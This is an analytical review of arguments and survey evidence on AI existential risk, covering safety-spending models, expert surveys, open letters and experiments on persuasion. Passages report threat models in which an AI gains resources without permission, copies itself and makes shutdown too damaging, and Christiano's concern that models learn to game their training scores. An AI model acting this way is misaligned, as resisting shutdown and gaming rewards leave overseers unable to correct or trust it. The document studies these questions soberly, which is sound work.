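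The assumed value of life matters just as much, though it is less visible. The limits that Growiec and Prettner report follow from their formulas if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, as though someone on $47,000 a year could live on one dollar a year. That makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones, who works from American safety policy, values it at 6 years of consumption. Using his value in their formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

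Their estimate of what safety is worth is more convincing. Even with risk aversion of 1, they find that people should give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in an economy growing at 30% a year it means living about seven years behind where one would otherwise be. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80%. The weak point is the assumption that money could remove the whole risk. These calculations also show what people ought to pay, not what investors actually expect, though interest rates may offer some evidence of that.

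### Guesses without a track record

All these calculations start from a guessed probability. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that there are no precedents or even close analogies to estimate it from, and the experts they list give figures from 0% to almost 100%. According to *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting shows that specialists consistently overestimate dangers from their own field and that forecasts rapidly become less accurate as they reach further ahead. Nobody has evidence that could show whether 1% or 0.1% is the better guess, but Jones's model recommends spending about a sixth of national output at 1% and nothing at 0.1%.

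Price replies that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risk often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. He has a point, since the Shuttle eventually lost two of its 135 flights, close to what NASA's engineers had estimated. But the engineers who warned about the seals had helped to design the system they were worried about, whereas nobody has had a superintelligent system to examine. Price himself describes the engineers' expertise as exceptionally clear-cut.

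The objection is therefore a sound argument against setting exact budgets and exact limits on acceptable risk. It is a much weaker argument for ignoring the danger, because the lack of a track record is no more evidence for a 0.01% chance of catastrophe than for a 10% chance.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Critics suspect that arguments for heeding a small chance of catastrophe work like a thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill a billion billion people. He is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply the probability by the loss, he can always name enough victims to make handing over the wallet look sensible. Similarly, once all future generations are at stake, any chance of extinction, however remote, seems to outweigh every ordinary concern.

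This complaint applies especially to the advice to avoid ruin above all else. *The Precautionary Principle* applied that advice to genetically modified organisms, although farmers had been growing such crops commercially since the 1990s. Opponents of almost any new technology could cite the same advice if they could describe how the technology might go wrong everywhere at once.

Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are very far from tiny, but this will satisfy only someone who trusts those probabilities, which are untested guesses. Jones's spending model contains a better answer, although he did not design it for this purpose. He counts only people who are alive and gives each life a finite value, so a small enough risk, such as 0.1% in his main case, justifies no spending. Counting trillions of possible future people can still justify acting on a tiny chance, so the objection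 is a serious problem for arguments that rest on the whole future of humanity, but not for the more modest case for insurance.

### What caution costs

If AI would cure diseases, people will die while they wait for it. In a second model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With risk aversion of 2, the largest one-off chance of extinction that society should accept then rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra luxuries do, so they can directly offset a risk of death.

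By a rough calculation, an AI that halved a death rate of 1% a year would save about 40 million lives a year in a world of eight billion people. On a simple count of lives, postponing such an AI for a year is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. People who favour a pause seldom say how much they expect a year's delay to lower that chance.

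Caution might even make extinction more likely. An economics paper quoted in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* argues that people who care about long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress. Vaccines protect against plagues, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Compounding risk can then be a reason to move faster. If the world faces a 1% risk every year until it develops a defence, developing it in ten years instead of twenty cuts the total risk from 18% to just under 10%.

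This is correct when the danger comes from waiting. If it comes from the new technology itself, moving faster brings the danger closer and leaves less time to prepare. Growiec and Prettner think AI is by far the larger threat. They roughly estimate that without AI, humanity could expect to last at least thousands of years, even allowing for nuclear and biological weapons.

This is the strongest objection, because even someone who accepts the catastrophe argument has to count the lives that would be lost to a delay. But it is mainly an argument against stopping or slowing AI. Jones's spending estimate assumes that companies will build it anyway, and someone who wants AI's cures as soon as possible can still support a large safety budget.

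### Whether people would step in

Many sceptics expect ordinary good sense to prevent a catastrophe. They have mostly said so in interviews and opinion pieces, so *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates their case as explicit premises to test it. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and the paper rejects the sceptics' arguments throughout, but readers can check each step of its reasoning.

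One argument is that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, foolish or malicious. On this view, society already has good reasons to restrain such people, so it has little need to study AI takeovers as well. Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* similarly argues that an accident that killed millions would be more likely to involve a flawed and fairly stupid system, perhaps one connected to nuclear weapons, than a superintelligent one.

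Swoboda and colleagues reply that the first premise is either doubtful or empty. Researchers working separately might each behave responsibly and still together produce something dangerous. A defender could call that a collective frailty, but then every technological accident would count as frailty and the premise would give no guidance. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the extreme scenarios. This reply weakens the claim that nobody needs to study takeovers. It doesn't answer the Noema essay's point about flawed systems, which could reasonably affect how a safety budget is divided.

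The other argument is that humanity will have several chances to intervene. For AI to cause a catastrophe, people would have to build a superintelligent system, let it control its own supplies of energy and chips, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was himself warning of an existential risk, mainly from people misusing AI.

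Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances to intervene would help little, because a system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could obtain resources without permission, copy itself to other machines and make a shutdown too damaging to attempt. Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, so it will not persuade a sceptic who expects many weaker systems to fail visibly first. As with Carlsmith and Garfinkel, the disagreement is about whether people would notice the early failures and act on them.

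The best chance to prevent a catastrophe comes before anyone builds a system that could cause one. People would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, because AI models have gained new abilities unexpectedly and no leading laboratory heeded the pause letter.

The *Challenger* disaster shows that a warning is not always enough. An engineer at the company that supplied the seals predicted a catastrophe six months before the launch. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous, and their managers at first agreed. The managers changed their minds after NASA officials objected, and the launch went ahead. Those managers at least had the authority to listen to the engineers and call for a delay. Price, writing in 2024, could find no institution with equivalent authority over AI.

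## Expert warnings and what a listener can infer from them

Someone who accepts the case for insuring against a small chance of catastrophe still needs a probability, and most people can only get one from an expert. Some individual researchers give very high estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of human extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, unless governments regulate AI or companies slow down together. The typical estimate in surveys of larger groups is far lower.

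### What AI researchers answer

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people they contacted. To test how much wording mattered, they randomly gave each person one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

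| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

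Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the people asked about it gave a higher median, as the second row shows. Different people answered the broader question, but the two groups were assigned at random. Respondents were most likely reporting a rough impression of the danger, which felt larger when the question mentioned control.

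About 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Faster progress would make 38% more optimistic, while 35% preferred slower progress. Of eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, the researchers rated taking actions to gain power the least likely. It was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%, and Carlsmith's argument depends on it. More than half said that people's concerns about AI risk come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, but 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

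Critics have attacked these surveys since the previous round in 2022. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* pointed out that only 162 of that year's 738 respondents had answered the question about losing control. A widely repeated claim about "half of all AI researchers" therefore rested on 81 people's answers. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, replies in its *FAQ* that it assigned the questions at random, so each subgroup should resemble the rest. It adds that everyone who finished the survey also answered a similar question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)".

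That is a good answer about sampling within the survey, but it doesn't address who agreed to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate concern. In the most extreme case, where every researcher who didn't take part thinks the risk is negligible, only 6% to 8% of those invited would put it at 10% or more. The true share is probably well above that, but nobody knows by how much.

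### A panel of risk specialists

The 12% chance of catastrophe that Alsumaria reported comes from a newer study of a different kind of expert. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 people from 37 countries who worked on AI and its harms in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Between September and November 2025, they ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

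For each of 24 listed risks that they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things such as democracy or privacy. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and a 21% chance from weapons and cyberattacks if companies and governments carried on as they were. Both estimates fell to 12%, Alsumaria's figure, if people took practical, cost-effective precautions.

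Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks, including false information (12.8%), had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A reader cannot add the percentages together because a single disaster could count under several risks.

Saeri and colleagues give reasons why the estimates may be too high. People could nominate themselves to take part, and only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey. Experts rated only risks in their own specialities, where they may be most alarmed. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although one tournament counted only disasters that killed 800 million people.

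Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the analysis. The panel rated finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. CFO Dive, a news site for finance chiefs, reported that "rogue or weaponized" AI poses 10% odds of catastrophic harm by 2030, but 10% was a reference line the researchers used to compare risks. The panel's estimates for weapons and dangerous capabilities were above that line in both scenarios. A finance director may still find CFO Dive's version easier to act on than a warning of extinction, because a loss of 100 billion dollars can be entered in an ordinary risk register.

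### Familiarity and concern

Many people who build AI have never studied the arguments that it could be catastrophic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or published work in the field, out of 1,090 who were emailed. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea, central to Carlsmith's argument, that power is useful for almost any goal. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated.

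Experts' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others saw future AI as an agent that would try to preserve itself. Those who knew the safety literature were more likely to be in the second group. For example, 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

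Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated, and the most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about machine learning itself.

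Field also tested whether arguments could move these experts. Each read one of four passages:

- a summary of fears about AI's goals by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook;
- an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies;
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk, for comparison.

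Readers rated Russell's passage the most plausible, but their opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the passages. One reader objected to extrapolating "naively from a graph". Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it provides no evidence that one good article will persuade a sceptical engineer.

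### How much expertise is worth

Expertise in building AI covers only part of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. People who train models can judge better than most what the models will soon be able to do, and perhaps how hard it is to control their goals. But the argument also depends on how institutions behave, such as whether governments would react in time or whether a company would release a system it distrusted, and AI researchers have no special training in that.

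AI researchers have forecast poorly even in their own field. When Grace and colleagues asked them for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they instead gave respondents specific years and asked for probabilities, the answer was 34 years away. Respondents also expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it solved some within three. They underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this doesn't tell us whether 5% is too low a probability for extinction, because a system can improve quickly and remain under control.

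Non-experts are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. A listener can reasonably infer from the surveys that many well-informed people won't rule out disaster, but should not treat 5% as a measurement of the risk.

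Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached it separately. Ten engineers who each inspect a bridge and find a crack provide much stronger evidence than one who finds it and nine who read the report. Worried people also gather in the same places. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people about to hear a talk at Harvard University answered a version of the question from the 2023 survey, and their median estimate was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. A journalist looking for experts at such an event would find plenty of alarm. The Delphi method has a related weakness, because panellists who have read one another's answers may converge without learning anything new.

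In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate 71 possible developments, from AI creating jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts generally saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and thought the developments more likely to happen. So expert opinion alone is unlikely to explain why an ordinary person is more afraid of AI than the typical expert.

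### When experts disagree

Field cites estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe that range from under 1% (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). A listener who can't tell which experts are right might average their estimates, but the result depends on the method. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, roughly half the pessimist's estimate. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same at any level, is 1.4%. Some forecasters prefer it because it gives the optimist's confidence as much weight as the pessimist's.

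Disagreement among experts does not justify ignoring the risk. Under Price's argument, sceptics must show that the chance of catastrophe is extremely small, and disagreement does not show that. But the disagreement also counts against people who are nearly certain of doom, because most researchers with access to the same arguments do not share their certainty.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He fears that training rewards AI systems for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that they are learning to game the scoring. Geoffrey Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

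In the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

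Sceptics of this kind are harder to dismiss than those who said AI would never work, because they accept most of what it can already do. They disagree with Christiano mainly about how quickly ability turns into power, and his record in machine learning does not settle that. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses does not fully answer him either, since a system that seized power would not depend on being adopted.

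### What a signature means

Many people learn what experts think from open letters, which hide differences of opinion that a survey would reveal. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the March 2023 pause letter in the weeks after it appeared, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Most of them did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and almost none expected companies to pause.

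Some signatories barely agreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signatory had not read the whole letter. These people signed because they wanted politicians and the public to pay attention, or because they hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, compared the AI industry's habits unfavourably with those of railway engineering.

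Their worries included false information, fraud, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots, badly paid data workers and the power of a few large companies. James Koppel, an exception, was extremely worried about existential risk and argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

The 37 people who replied are a small share of the thousands who signed, and they may differ from those who did not reply. Still, their answers confirm that signing did not necessarily mean accepting the catastrophe argument. The one-sentence statement that followed in May is better evidence of what its signatories thought, because extinction was the only concern about AI that they could have been endorsing.

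### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics such as *Nature*'s editors suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies by attracting investment and holding off regulation. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* expressed similar suspicion about the one-sentence statement. This theory fits the fact that the bosses who signed the statement did not have to give up anything, make any commitments or stop building AI. But it does not explain why academics with no AI company to promote say similar things. People in the industry also don't seem especially keen to spread alarm. In Field's survey, industry professionals were slightly more inclined than academics to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, though the survey included only about 18 industry professionals.

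OpenAI has also attacked people who spread such warnings. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) reports that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the chief executive, Sam Altman. A company that simply profited from fear would have little reason to do that, though it might welcome a dignified warning that makes it look responsible and resent an angry one that calls for shutting it down. The marketing theory therefore plausibly explains some statements by some executives, but it is a poor explanation of expert concern in general.

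A listener can judge whether a warning is sincere by asking how likely the speaker would be to give it without believing it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an insider sincerely believes the danger is serious. If 90% of believers would sign a public statement, and 60% of non-believers would sign it for the publicity, a signature raises your estimate only to 60%. If 10% of believers would give up a well-paid job over the danger, but only 1% of non-believers would, a resignation raises your estimate to about 91%. These percentages are invented, but the principle is familiar to investors, who often learn more from what executives do with their own shares than from what they say about the company.

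Resignations, such as the one at Anthropic in September 2026, are good evidence of sincerity. They are weaker evidence that the warning is correct, because sincere people can be wrong, and colleagues who had seen the same systems stayed. But those colleagues had salaries and shares to lose, so their silence is not strong evidence that the warning is wrong. A resignation is stronger evidence for the warning when the person leaving had access to information that outsiders lack and can describe something specific that others could check.

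A company can also lose business by delaying a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Rivals could use that time to get ahead, which makes the announcement more credible than a signature on a warning. But a rich company can afford a six-week delay, and the delay earns it a reputation for caution. A delay long enough to drive away major customers would be much stronger evidence that the company believes its warnings.

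Statements that go against the speaker's own interest also deserve more weight than general warnings. A developer that publishes a test in which its own model behaved dangerously gives critics and regulators something to use against it. A general warning about AI spreads any harm across every company, and new rules might even hurt smaller competitors more. Reassurance deserves the same scrutiny, because an executive who says the risks are under control has at least as much to gain from being believed as one who says they are grave.

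### Telling people that experts agree

Campaigners often assume that people will worry more once they learn that experts are worried. The gateway belief model, which psychologists developed largely from research on climate change, describes how this could work. In this model, a message first raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. That changes what they believe and how they feel about the issue, which makes them more willing to support action. The psychologist Sander van der Linden explains in PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* that perceived agreement is the "gateway" because the other changes follow from it.

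The early steps are much better established than the later ones. beSpacific's *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* describes an experiment with 10,527 people. After reading about the consensus, the typical participant had a more accurate idea of it than about 68% of people who had not read the message. The typical reader was also more worried than about 52% of those who had not read it, where 50% would mean no effect. The message did not directly increase support for public action. Landrum and Slater note that other researchers have challenged the model on several detailed points.

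Researchers have now tested the model on AI, but with a favourable message. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), in the journal *Science Communication*, reports two experiments in which people read that scientists agreed about socially beneficial AI. The message led some people to perceive more agreement, and they then held more favourable beliefs and felt more hope, which made them more supportive of AI research and more willing to raise awareness of it. The message worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among those who trusted scientists to do so.

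These experiments provide no direct evidence about fear. A message that experts agree on a danger might work through the same steps, or people might resist it because it is unpleasant. A more basic difficulty is that AI experts do not agree that catastrophe is likely, whereas climate scientists did agree on the main claim about climate change. An honest campaigner could say that 70% of researchers in the 2023 survey wanted safety research to get more priority, but not that scientists agree AI will kill everyone.

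The public may also be less willing to defer to AI scientists than to other scientists. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), people view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, chiefly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences. That negative view might make an AI scientist's warning less persuasive, but the concern about unintended consequences might make it more persuasive. Political ideology was a much weaker predictor of views of AI science than of climate science, so a warning about AI could still persuade people of different parties.

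### Changing the messenger

Researchers can test directly whether the messenger matters by giving people identical warnings and changing only the name attached. Very few have done this for AI warnings, and even fewer for warnings of extinction.

The closest design is a Chinese online experiment with 635 adults, conducted in April 2026 and described in Zhang (2026), *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The experiment varied whether the risk was visible and whether the information came from AI itself, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. The description of the data includes no results. With twelve versions of the message, only about 53 people can have seen each one.

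*Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ten small surveys of Americans and Dutch people that dealt more directly with extinction. Researchers showed each group of 50 a different media item about existential risk from AI, and the effects varied considerably between items. But the items differed in their arguments and style as well as their speakers, so nobody can tell how much of the variation was due to the speaker. No experiment of this sort has compared a company head with a researcher who has just resigned, which would best test whether the public distinguishes between warnings that require a sacrifice from the speaker and warnings that don't.

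## Experiments on whether the arguments change minds

When *Nature*'s editors asked people to stop talking about AI doomsday, they were partly claiming that hearing about extinction makes people pay less attention to the harm AI does now. A week later, as Price recounts, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that people worried about an AI apocalypse obsess over one kind of catastrophe and leave out many others. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have since tested whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, and their experiments are also the best evidence on whether such warnings persuade anybody.

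### The distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments from February, May and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, about 9,300 of them American and the rest British. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting data so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

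Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, which presented AI as an existential threat to one group, as a source of immediate harms such as bias and false information to another, and as a benefit to the third. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in writing quality.

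The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. An average rise of a quarter of a point would result if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest didn't change. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. With that many hypotheses, three or four would pass the usual significance test even if the headlines had no effect.

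Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first study, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Perhaps alarming news about AI makes people more suspicious of it in general.

Only the second study gives the distraction claim any support. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than people who had read nothing. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The headlines also seemed to make people rate immediate harms as more likely, by 0.36 points, though the evidence for this was much weaker. In the third study, Hoes and Gilardi asked 4,800 new people both questions and found no clear effect on either answer. A rough calculation from their published figures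 suggests that extinction headlines might distract readers slightly, but are unlikely to lower perceived impact by more than about 0.2 points, less than half the drop in the second study.

News coverage of the research went a little further than the data. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) quotes Gilardi saying that respondents were much more worried about present risks. In the study, respondents rated immediate harms as more likely and more within AI's capability, but they gave immediate harms and existential risks about the same score for how significant each would be if it happened.

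That is a strange answer, since nearly everyone would say on reflection that the end of humanity is worse than a biased hiring system. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to show the difference, or people may have pictured something milder than extinction. Either way, it is a problem for anyone hoping to persuade the public with Price's "big bang, low bar", because that argument only works on people who think the catastrophe would be far worse than harms like biased hiring.

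The experiments cannot settle whether extinction warnings distract institutions from other dangers. A survey respondent can mark two dangers as serious without choosing between them, but a parliamentary committee with time for six hearings, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to leave something out. We can't infer what it would leave out from the ratings of people who have just read five headlines. *Nature*'s editors could accept every number in the study and still maintain that governments had spent 2023 on the wrong problem. To test that, someone would have to go through agendas, grants and laws and work out what they would have contained without the extinction warnings, which is much harder than running a survey.

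*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post welcoming the result, argues that claims that one worry about AI distracts from others are generally false. It concedes that focus can be limited, especially in politics, and that critics who hear five concerns may attack the weakest and ignore the other four. The title of Hoes and Gilardi's article says without qualification that existential risk narratives do not distract from immediate harms. SciTechDaily quotes the team more cautiously, as saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

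### One argument at a time

AI Impacts tested the ten arguments it had collected for fearing extinction from AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

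In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% (about 100 people) raised it and 15% (about 75) lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a very small change compared with the average answer of around 24%. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap that wide between the two groups would still appear about 6% of the time.

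An earlier poll had the opposite result. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, often after saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts thinks this was because it had printed counterarguments under each argument. Estimates rose on average in later polls without the counterarguments. Chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7, but people were not randomly assigned to the polls, so something else may have differed between them.

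A sceptic can take this as a sign that the arguments are weak, since a few lines of objection were enough to defeat them. A believer can answer that people relax once they see any reply, even a bad one. One reader suggested printing a response after each counterargument. If estimates then rose again, that would suggest people were siding with whichever argument they read last.

The way people entered their answers also mattered. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People with buttons gave much lower estimates, probably because two of the buttons read "under 1%" and "1–5%", which made small numbers seem reasonable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Some of the apparent persuasion in these polls is therefore just imprecise placement of the slider.

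AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. It introduced this eleventh text, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. The text ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, but third from the top for being compelling. Some people may have meant that it was a convincing argument about music. If so, asking people whether an argument is compelling is a poor way to find out whether it has made them more worried.

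Campaigners often cite experts, but the argument from expert opinion did worst of the real arguments. A likely reason is that the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, so readers who had started with a higher estimate learned that experts were less worried than they were. The arguments that did best were about human processes getting out of control: people using AI to impose a future that others hate, dangerous tools spreading, and events moving too fast. Arguments about AI systems with their own goals came next. Only about 45 people read each text, so the exact order means little.

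### Articles and videos

Most people encounter these arguments in the news. *Paper summary* reports ten small surveys, each testing a different article or video. Alexia Georgiadis ran them for a group that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks. The items included a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a Vox article that makes the case in 500 words. Across all 500 participants, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

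Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause human extinction. After seeing a media item, an average of 40% either moved AI up their list or added it for the first time, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. This figure can overstate the net effect, because the scoring rule counted anyone who moved AI down as showing no effect. Under the same rule, the AI Impacts arguments would be reported as raising awareness in 20% of people, without mention of the 15% who moved the other way.

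The rise in the average from 13.5% to 20.3% doesn't have that flaw, because it also counts people who became less worried. But every group saw something alarming about AI, so there was no control group to show how much answers change when people simply face the same question twice. Georgiadis found participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and one commenter warned that its American users were unusually educated and liberal, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi used Prolific too, but balanced their samples by ideology.

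The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, repeated the exercise in April 2023 with seven new items and 350 Americans. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for shutting down advanced AI development, produced the 11-point rise.

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more, and its two Fox News items raised concern the least. On extinction estimates, however, a Fox video did about as well as *The Economist*, and another *Time* article tied for last. With only one or two items from each outlet, nobody can separate the effect of trust in the outlet from the effect of the piece's quality.

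Before participants saw any material, they were asked to name three events that could cause human extinction. In December 2022, about 7% named AI. By April 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT and a few weeks after the pause letter, about 12% did, though seven in eight still did not. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary news had raised awareness.

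### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised objections in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and afterwards Soares took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event.

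The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People picked from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the median could not have risen by less. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. They were asked to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so someone who answered 70% but expected governments to step in might put the actual risk much lower.

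How much people moved depended on what they already knew. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
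| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

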